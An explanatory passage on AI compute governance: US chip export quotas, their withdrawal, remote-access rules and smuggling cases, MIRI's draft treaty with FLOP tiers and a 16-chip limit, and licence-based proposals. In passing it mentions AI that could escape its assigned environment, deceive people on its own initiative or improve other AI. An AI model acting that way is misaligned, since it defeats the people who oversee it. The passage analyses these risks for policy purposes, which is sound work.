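Data-centre operators could obtain more chips by applying for approved status. An operator approved for one country could hold up to 633 million TPP there in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s), rising to 5,064 million in 2027 (about 320,000 H100s). The bureau chose these limits to keep each operator's cluster about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced models. Companies based in the United States or the 18 allies could apply for a single approval covering many countries. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their computing power in the United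 States and those allies, and could place no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) sets out a separate exception for small orders. Each buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or just under 1,700 H100s, without a licence. That would have been enough for most universities and small firms.

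Suppose a university in a middle-group country wanted 500 H100s, a telephone company wanted 20,000 and a data-centre operator wanted 100,000. The university would certify that it was within the annual limit, and the exporter would notify the bureau, as required for shipments of about 200 H100s or more. The telephone company would need a licence, and its order would use 40 per cent of the national quota. The data-centre operator would need approved status because its order was twice the quota, and even then it could not have held all 100,000 chips until the last quarter of 2025.

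The bureau counted only licensed chips towards the national quota, so the university's and the operator's chips would not have used any of it. Three approved operators could have held 960,000 H100s between them by 2027, in a country whose quota was about 50,000. Thirty separate buyers could together have imported about 51,000 more a year under the small-order exception. The quota therefore limited large purchases by companies that the bureau had not vetted, but did not cap a country's total computing power.

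The rule gave researchers fairly useful access but did not fully guarantee it. The small-order exception spared them from waiting for a licence, but nobody had to sell them chips, and approval of larger orders was only presumed. The rule also let people use advanced models over the internet, so a scientist who needed a model's answers could get them without owning restricted hardware.

### Security conditions, reports and resale

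Approved operators had to report twice a year on the chips they held at each site, and the bureau could review their records in person. Operators approved for a single country also had to list their customers and explain how they would show that the chips had not left it. All approved operators had to protect their buildings around the clock, vet staff who had unescorted access, and obtain a yearly security certificate from an outside assessor.

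The rule also restricted resale. An approved operator could move chips only to another of its own approved sites without separate permission. The small-order exception did not allow buyers to pass chips on within their country. It also treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, so a company could not increase its allowance by creating subsidiaries.

Chips that an owner lost, damaged or resold no longer counted towards the limits, so an operator could have smuggled out a thousand chips, reported them as lost and imported a thousand replacements. Operators had to explain such losses in their reports, but the bureau would have had to investigate to know whether the explanations were true. Its main penalties were to withdraw an operator's status and refuse it more chips, neither of which would have recovered the missing ones.

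### What the chips could be used for

A chip quota limits how much computing a country can do at once, but not what it computes. The bureau was mainly concerned about the most advanced models, which it defined as those trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. It called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. The table shows how long the chips in each allowance would take to do that much computing at 40 per cent of their full speed, a realistic rate for a large training run.

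| Allowance | Million TPP | H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's small orders for one buyer | 26.9 | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| National quota | 790 | 49,900 | 2 months |
| Approved operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 2.4 months |
| Approved operator in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 9 days |

The small-order exception was therefore safe by the bureau's own measure, but the national quota allowed enough chips to train an advanced model if one owner controlled them all. Over three years, those chips could complete 18 such training runs. The quota resembled an Iran nuclear deal that would have capped centrifuges but not the enrichment level or the stock of uranium.

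The bureau therefore added some limits on use. Approved operators could not train a model above 10^26 FLOP outside the favoured countries, or rent out chips for that purpose to companies based elsewhere. Exporting such a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, required a licence unless the developer had published them. For buyers under the national quota, the bureau relied mainly on the leading developers having far larger clusters. It aimed to preserve a lead, so a middle-group country could eventually build models as capable as those that had worried the bureau in 2025, provided the leaders had moved further ahead.

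### Withdrawal in May 2025

The outgoing administration allowed 120 days for comment, which left President Trump's officials to decide whether to apply the rule (The Japan Times, *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips*, 2025). On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The Trump administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations (Steptoe, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, 2025).

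Chip makers and cloud companies had made similar arguments since January. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* reports that Nvidia's Ned Finkle thought the rule would weaken American competitiveness without reducing any threat. Oracle's Ken Glueck called the rule "extreme regulatory overreach". Both companies stood to lose sales, though their predictions could still be right.

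Some allies objected to being placed in the middle group. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, and the European Commission argued in January 2025 that the whole EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

The bureau argued that a worldwide licence requirement would make diversion to China harder. It also thought that spreading advanced models and large clusters in stages would give governments time to understand the risks of each generation and develop safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the rule and wanted a lower limit on the exception for small orders, because it thought smugglers could exploit it. The bureau never enforced the quotas, so there is no direct evidence on whether they would have reduced smuggling or caused American companies to lose their lead.

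In place of the rule, the bureau issued guidance on preventing diversion, on chips used to train AI models and on the use of advanced Chinese chips, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that, under earlier controls that still applied, exporters needed licences for about 40 countries, and for companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries wherever they operated. Much of the former middle group could now import chips without a national ceiling.

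### Volume limits on sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China in return for a 25 per cent payment to the US government. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The second limit covers memory speed, which TPP does not measure.

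Under this policy, exporters could send China at most half as many units of a given chip as they sold to customers in the United States. If American customers bought a million H200s, China could receive 500,000, ten times the quota that the diffusion rule had set for a country in the middle group. Because the limit rises with American sales, it protects the United States' relative advantage but sets no fixed ceiling on China's computing power.

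Exporters also had to certify that American buyers had enough supply and that sales to China would not take manufacturing capacity away from chips for those buyers. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) adds that a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and that applicants had to identify their customers' remote users in certain countries. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, Chinese regulators discussed limits of their own that would tie imports to purchases of Chinese chips, which would protect domestic makers such as Huawei.

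Supporters of these sales hoped access to the H200 would slow China's efforts to make its own chips, while the newest American designs stayed off limits. Critics in Congress thought the controls were already too weak. The dispute matters for any chip quota because a seller can cap only the chips it controls, and a tight cap gives buyers a reason to develop alternatives.

### Smuggling and rented computing power

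The best-known suspected case of diversion involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China and also rents computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese companies. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Moving restricted chips to China without a licence is smuggling, but Chinese companies could legally rent many of the same chips abroad. A quota based on where chips are located would count chips rented out in Malaysia against Malaysia's quota, even if a Chinese developer used all of them.

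The response was slow. According to the government's timeline in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it by June 2025. A general rule on remote access followed only in November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The diffusion rule had treated 12 months as a full generation of AI models, so the gap in the rules lasted longer than the lead the quotas were meant to protect.

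Politics may have contributed to the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a rupture with China. When a single government sets and enforces a cap, its other interests can delay its response even after investigators have found a problem.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed the diffusion rule from the regulations, along with its small-order exception and its scheme for approved data centres. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes new licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exemptions. None of these countries has a fixed national quota.

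The rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will rent out more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 750 H100s, which would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent of full speed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts renting them to such customers. China's government objected that the new restrictions contradicted an understanding between the US and Chinese leaders, according to Moroses's *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (2026).

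The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company might still rent 7,000 H100s by taking 700 from each of ten unconnected data centres. It could not easily train one large model on them, because sharing the work would probably make the sites "linked", but it could run existing models or many smaller experiments. To notice this, someone would have to compare customer records across competing companies and several countries. The rule makes exporters and data centres responsible for the first check, requiring them to find out who ultimately owns their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if a data centre refuses to provide this information, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

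## A draft treaty with three tiers of AI training

The American chip quotas limited how many machines a country could buy, but mostly didn't restrict how it used them. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, published a draft agreement that would limit both the machines and the training. It would let people keep using existing AI models while halting work towards artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) justifies the halt on the grounds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and Scher and colleagues argue that even this would justify the agreement.

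The United States and China would lead the arrangement as the first members of an Executive Council. A technical body would approve training runs and keep a register of chips, and either country could veto its decisions. The agreement would have no expiry date. The authors expect a halt to last, possibly for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).

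### The limits on training and chips

| | Free | Inspected | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Below 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Post-training an existing model | Below 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Above 10^23 FLOP |
| Chips in one cluster | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | More than 16, in a declared facility | More than 16 anywhere else |

The draft counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower the total by training at a different numerical precision.

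Many existing models took more compute to train than the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10^24. Nobody could train either model from scratch under the agreement. A run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

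By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were above the ceiling, and developers had published the weights of many. No agreement could recall those copies, so the draft treaty lets people keep using the models but sets a lower limit on post-training to prevent heavy modification. This limit applies to each run, and Article IV has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Unless negotiators closed that gap, a developer might split a large run into several smaller ones, although inspectors could refuse to approve any above 10^22 FLOP.

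### How 16 chips limit a training run

Nobody outside a building can see how many operations its computers have performed, but inspectors can count chips. The draft uses the chip limit to make secret training slow. Suppose a research group owns exactly 16 H100s, the most it may keep without monitoring. Each performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at full speed, so at the 40 per cent rate assumed earlier for the American quotas, their combined speed is:

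**16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s**

At this rate the group reaches 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 FLOP in about five years. It would need 20 years to match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues use assumptions more favourable to a violator, 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent of full speed, and estimate 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. On either estimate, the group could secretly do work that requires approval, but would struggle to reach the ceiling.

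The chip limit is much less effective at enforcing the post-training cap. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in six months at 40 per cent of full speed, or in about ten weeks on the authors' assumptions. A small team could therefore take a powerful published model and retrain it beyond the legal limit without owning enough chips to trigger an inspection.

Larger clusters reach every limit quickly. The times below again assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of full speed.

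| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

A data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP within a working day and reach 100 times that amount in 29 days. Periodic inspections like those used for nerve agents would come too late, so the draft requires continuous monitoring of declared clusters. Scher and colleagues accept that keeping the chips shortens the breakout time. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using them to run existing models.

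To prevent developers from avoiding the limit by dividing a large cluster into small ones, the draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them, or work jointly on a task. One building can therefore hold at most two eight-chip servers within the limit. The draft also closes a gap in the American quotas, which did not account for memory, by limiting a cluster's total memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for an H100, so a laboratory could keep only nine H200s without monitoring.

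The draft sets the limit at 16 chips because very few individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A higher limit would let a hidden group train faster, while a lower one would be harder to enforce. MIRI thinks governments could easily find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably those of 10,000, but it is unsure about 1,000 and expects serious difficulty below 100. It concedes that the 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable", yet the draft suggests the limit might have to fall to eight.

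### What researchers would keep

Anyone could keep running models made before the agreement, including those far above the ceiling. Owners of large data centres could keep them, with inspectors present. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a declared facility and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. The draft explicitly permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, as long as the research does not advance general abilities.

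A hypothetical hospital laboratory wants to train a new model on medical scans, using 5 × 10^22 FLOP. On 16 H100s this would take three months, so the laboratory rents 64 in a declared data centre and expects to finish in 23 days. Before it starts, its government must give the technical body all the training code and data, and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China, both present at the data centre, must then approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes. The inspectors may examine the patients' scans under supervision but may not remove any data.

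During the run, the laboratory can make only small changes that the technical body has approved in advance. The technical body can request copies of the partly trained model and pause the work if the model shows worrying abilities.

The technical body can also exempt whole fields, and the draft mentions medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. An exemption could create a presumption of approval or even allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP. Without one, the laboratory has only a weak guarantee of access, because Article IV sets no deadline for a decision and gives the laboratory no right of appeal. Two rival governments can each refuse, so an unrelated dispute between them could delay the hospital's work.

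### The list of approved techniques

Any training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on a list that the technical body maintains. The draft defines techniques broadly to include a model's architecture, the algorithms that adjust its weights, ways of selecting or generating data, and methods of dividing work between chips. Prompting (writing better instructions for a finished model) does not count, because it leaves the weights unchanged.

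The list would work mainly as a check on secret research. MIRI expects the list to include methods that existed before the agreement and leave out most later ones. If inspectors found an unfamiliar algorithm in the hospital's code, that would be evidence of forbidden research. A group that developed such an algorithm on hidden chips also could not use it in the large monitored data centres, where it would be most valuable.

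An approved list is stricter than a list of banned techniques, since any new technique is unlawful above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body accepts it. This avoids the kind of delay that left Novichok agents outside the Schedule 1 rules. But even a harmless improvement to the hospital's model, such as a better way of handling blurred scans, might need the technical body's permission. Either the United States or China can veto an addition to the list.

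### Why the draft restricts research on algorithms

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. If that continued, then after a little over four years an unrestricted run of 10^22 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained at the 10^24 ceiling when the treaty began. The safe size for an unmonitored cluster would shrink just as quickly, from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

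Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the FLOP required by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips than present methods, and the training limits would then have little effect.

The chip limit would not prevent much of this research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, well within the free allowance. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at larger scale, and testing them there takes more chips. The limit would therefore slow algorithm research, but probably not enough to keep a FLOP ceiling meaningful for decades.

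### What counts as restricted research

Article VIII covers four kinds of work:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing it needs
- ways of training a model across scattered sites, or of evading the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

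The technical body's research division would class each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work if they let the division monitor and review it. Governments would have to prevent prohibited work, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The division could revise these boundaries as AI changed, subject to the two countries' vetoes.

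Unlike the training rules, Article VIII has no minimum scale. A student with one graphics card needs no approval for a small training run, but would break the agreement by using that run to test a prohibited idea. Like the 100 g exemption for nerve agents, the free tier does not make every purpose lawful. But the forbidden purpose in chemistry is to harm people, while a student who wants to make a language model that needs less compute to train may intend no harm.

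The boundary would often be hard to predict. Suppose a climate scientist develops a training method for weather forecasts that also turns out to halve the cost of training language models. The original project is permitted, but the result might not be, depending on whether the division regarded halving the cost as a "dramatic" reduction. Article IX requires governments to provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries of this kind, and the scientist might then be unable to publish.

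Governments would also have to penalise violations, and the authors suggest considering whether deliberately pursuing superintelligence should be a crime against humanity. Officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in their organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments could feasibly monitor the smaller group, but they would miss a newcomer with an original idea.

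Such rules would change how the field works, since AI researchers often publish papers and code as they work. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify the restrictions, including registering research plans in advance and reviewing results before publication. He also says researchers in high-risk areas could no longer work in public code repositories. Outsiders would then find it harder to check results, and students would learn less from current work. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions can be narrow enough to have a negligible effect outside AI, but accept that they may have to be fairly broad within it.

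Supporters can reply that the restrictions can be useful without stopping all research. Scher informally guesses that effort on the most advanced AI would fall to 1–10 per cent of its previous level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. If algorithmic progress slowed to a tenth of its former pace, models in the free tier would take about 42 years instead of four to match the abilities of models trained at the original ceiling. This assumes that progress depends on human effort, but Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Copies of an AI system are also much harder to find than people.

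### Why the thresholds are so low

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it has been trained, when a dangerous model would already exist. Developers can estimate training compute, measured in FLOP, in advance. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts text. MIRI argues that these laws cannot be used to identify a safe limit, because how well a model predicts text does not directly indicate whether it can do something dangerous. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

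MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after drafting it. At the rate of progress it cites, 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what had previously taken 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24. After two years, the inspected tier could therefore include new models as capable as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, although the ceiling looks several times too low for them today.

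The lower threshold has a more practical basis. A training run of 10^22 FLOP is too large for a hobbyist to start by accident, and models trained with that much compute had so far appeared harmless.

MIRI calls its choice of thresholds a gamble. The agreement would fail if someone could build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods known when it began, or with 10^22 FLOP and methods developed illegally afterwards. The technical body would test models from the inspected tier for signs that the thresholds were too high. Its head could lower them immediately for 30 days, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep them lower after that.

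The draft also assumes that people can safely run the models they already have. Its authors judged that the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence through their own research. If later models could, governments would have to monitor inference as well as training, which the authors consider more invasive and perhaps impossible. Each year of delay in adopting the agreement would add stronger models to those it lets people keep.

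### Treaty precedents and enforcement

Scher and colleagues borrow most of their provisions from existing law. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty set limits below what the major navies already had, forcing them to scrap dozens of warships. START I, signed in 1991, required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other where their strategic weapons were, much as the draft requires a register of chip clusters. These treaties are good precedents for counting large objects and for setting a limit below current levels.

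The precedents for restricting research are less reassuring. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop it from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Until 1996 the United States also used arms export rules to hold back private work on cryptography. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, biologists voluntarily agreed to guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with DNA. The paper acknowledges that precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that they will work for AI.

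If a country broke the rules, the others would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII would let them sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities, including those of countries that never joined. The draft cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for using force. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after those strikes, and bombing a data centre could have a similar effect if the country had hidden other chips. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

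### Objections to the draft

A reader responding to MIRI pointed out that European law begins to treat a general-purpose model as a systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, and that California defines a "frontier" model as one above 10^26. Those thresholds are 10 and 100 times MIRI's ceiling, even though the laws impose duties on developers and do not ban training. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposed bans with ceilings between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. Another reader calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of late 2025, and suggested allowing 64.

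The opposite criticism is that even the lowest enforceable cap may be too high. One commenter thought 10^20 FLOP might suffice for superintelligence, in which case a single H100 could do the training in little more than a day. No inspector could prevent that, so the commenter wanted a plan that did not depend on preventing it. The draft treaty addresses this by also restricting research, so that nobody discovers such an efficient method. That can work only if the method is still unknown when the agreement begins.

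Another objection is that the agreement would concentrate power, since it would put most AI chips under supervision, track researchers and give two governments control over what others may develop. The Executive Council could amend the agreement without the consent of other members, who could only make recommendations. The Council would also have to agree unanimously to any short-notice inspection of a suspected site, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, a power Iran did not have under the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States and China would still gather intelligence on each other, but smaller members would have to rely largely on what those two countries chose to reveal.

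Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse these powers, and Scher names political repression and the suppression of legitimate research as major risks. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. They propose narrow legal authority, shared control and transparency as safeguards. The comparison will persuade those who expect superintelligence soon. For anyone who doubts that it is near, the new powers would be a definite drawback, accepted to prevent a danger that might not arise.

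The draft would also delay the benefits of AI, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and the United States would give up its lead. Some AI safety researchers object that a ban would slow the alignment research that is supposed to allow the ban to end. They would rather keep developing more capable models under strict control, study them, and use them as research assistants. Scher and colleagues answer that a model capable of solving the hardest alignment problems might itself be too dangerous to build. As a partial compromise, the exemptions would let the technical body approve a large safety experiment, but only if neither country vetoed it.

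The authors concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They think leaders would act if they understood the danger, and note that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. They suggest reaching the agreement in stages. The United States and China could first promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then exchange confidential information about their most important systems and give notice of large training runs, and later accept binding limits. Arms control has often developed this way, but the authors warn that chips are spreading and algorithms are improving, so the 16-chip limit could be too high by the time a slow approach produced an agreement.

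## Higher training limits with licences or a single international laboratory

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Other proposals set the ceiling a thousand times higher and use licences to control training below it. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, aims to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Its later phases would build stable international institutions and then a science of AI that people can control.

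Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes the same ceiling in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Aguirre thinks the most serious risks come from AI that combines high intelligence, broad abilities and the capacity to act on its own. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the hardware controls, records and laws that would make any such ceiling enforceable.

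At the price per operation that MIRI gives for smaller runs, 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1 billion. No AI system had used that much when Aguirre wrote, so his ceiling would have kept every existing model legal while stopping developers from going much further. He calls a compute limit "a somewhat blunt tool" and doubts that it would prevent a disruptive AGI unless it were quite low. He therefore uses the limit mainly against superintelligence, and relies on licences and liability law to control less powerful systems.

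### The limits compared

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the proposed limits in July 2026. In the table, "regulated" can mean a licence, a reporting duty or monitoring.

| Proposal | Total FLOP: regulated above | Total FLOP: prohibited above | FLOP/s: regulated above | FLOP/s: prohibited above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^17 | 10^19 |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^18 | 10^20 |
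| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None | 10^25 | None | None |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | 16 H100s (about 1.6 × 10^16) | None |

Some of these figures mean something different in the original proposals. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s only as examples from other regulatory proposals, where crossing them brings closer scrutiny, and do not adopt either as a strict ceiling. Aguirre applies 10^20 FLOP/s to running a model, not to training it. His lower figures trigger a duty to report, while his licences depend mainly on what a system can do.

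In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre also counts the computing used to prepare a model's data and to modify the model after training. If a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers (distillation), the larger model's training counts too. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to distil a model that was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The small model's total is 5.01 × 10^26 FLOP, so the developer must report it, although the new run alone used only a tenth of the reporting threshold. This rule would close the gap in the draft treaty, which does not add up successive rounds of post-training. But the rule works only if developers know and disclose where their models and data came from.

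The higher limits would not stay effective for longer as algorithms improve. In both *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan, the ceiling is 100 times the level at which regulation begins, the same ratio as in the draft treaty. At the treaty's assumed rate of algorithmic progress, unregulated runs would also reach the capability originally possible at the ceiling in a little over four years. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower them whenever a model matches an earlier model's test results with less computing. A reader of *A Narrow Path* considered its vulnerability to better algorithms its main weakness, because monitoring large data centres does not easily stop people from finding them.

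### Why some proposals limit speed

A limit on FLOP/s determines how quickly a violator could break the limit on total FLOP. A cluster running at 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^27 FLOP in:

**10^27 ÷ 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or 116 days**

That is nearly four months. At 40 per cent of full speed, the realistic rate used earlier for the American chip quotas, it would take nine and a half months. Inspectors should plan for the shorter time, since a violator may run its chips more efficiently than they expect.

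| Speed (FLOP/s) | Approximate number of H100s | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 100 | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10^19 | 10,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10^20 | 100,000 | 28 hours | 116 days |

Under *A Narrow Path*, the fastest lawful cluster would need 3.2 years to reach the ceiling. The largest data centre that needs no licence would take just as long to train a model that requires one. If detection and response took a total of eight months, as in the invented example at the start, a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s would pass the breakout test, but a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would fail.

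A violator could save time by starting with a lawful model, much as a country could start with low-enriched uranium. If a model has been trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, a cluster running at 10^19 FLOP/s could supply the 10^26 FLOP needed to reach the ceiling in 116 days. But going slightly over the ceiling would probably add little ability, and the same cluster would need about 29 years to reach ten times the ceiling.

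The calculation also assumes that the violator uses one cluster. Ten clusters of 10^19 FLOP/s each could together reach 10^20 FLOP/s if they shared a training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research in which Google DeepMind trained models of comparable quality with about a hundredth of the usual communication capacity between chips. They expect limits on cluster size to become less useful as such methods improve, and would combine those limits with limits on total computing.

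Aguirre would limit speed for a different reason. He would cap how much computing an AI system can use each second to produce its outputs, and so how fast a trained system can work. This cap does not directly prevent somebody from training on a faster cluster. A million H100s, running at about 10^21 FLOP/s, could reach his ceiling in 12 days. To prevent this, he would require clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s to get regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. The governor would see how much computing the cluster had done and could refuse to allow more.

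Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a version that works without an internet connection. Each chip receives a licence for a fixed number of operations. After performing them, it stops or slows down until its owner obtains another licence. A licence for 10^21 FLOP would last an H100 about 12 days at full speed. Manufacturers could add this to existing chips through a software update, but a well-funded user might tamper with it or forge a licence.

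### Who needs a licence and what they must show

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American legislators, explains how licences would work below the ceiling. A company that wants to train a chatbot with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, must apply for a training licence and submit a detailed plan for managing the risks, including how it would shut the system down. The data centre it uses needs a compute licence because the facility runs above 10^17 FLOP/s. To keep that licence, the operator must track the data centre's hardware and check its customers' identities.

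If another firm later built a legal-advice service on the chatbot, it would need an application licence and would have to declare the service's purpose and sector. The regulator would approve the licence automatically if the service closely resembled one it had already licensed and added no significant abilities. This automatic approval is the brief's closest equivalent to an access guarantee. The brief sets no deadline for other decisions.

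Developers could not build AI of any size that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, escapes its assigned environment or improves other AI systems. In a version of the brief for other countries, ControlAI proposes letting regulators punish violations by withdrawing licences, deleting systems and prosecuting developers.

*A Narrow Path* proposes a ban on AI improving AI. One reader objected that the ban would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to help. The team behind the plan replied that it covers only "found systems", which come from mathematical optimisation, and not software that people write. The reader answered that nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, comes from optimisation. The definition therefore excludes ordinary software but still includes most modern AI.

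*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) asks for stronger proof than a risk plan. Developers in the middle tier would have to give affirmative evidence of safety before training, rather than continue until somebody found a danger. For example, they might have to show that they understood how a system reached its conclusions, that it could not deceive people on its own initiative, and that bypassing its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Miotti concedes that experts do not yet know how to provide such proof. A strict regulator might therefore refuse every application, effectively prohibiting the inspected tier, while a more lenient one would have to license systems whose safety nobody had proved.

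Aguirre would vary the requirements according to whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A safety case here is a developer's documented argument that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level.

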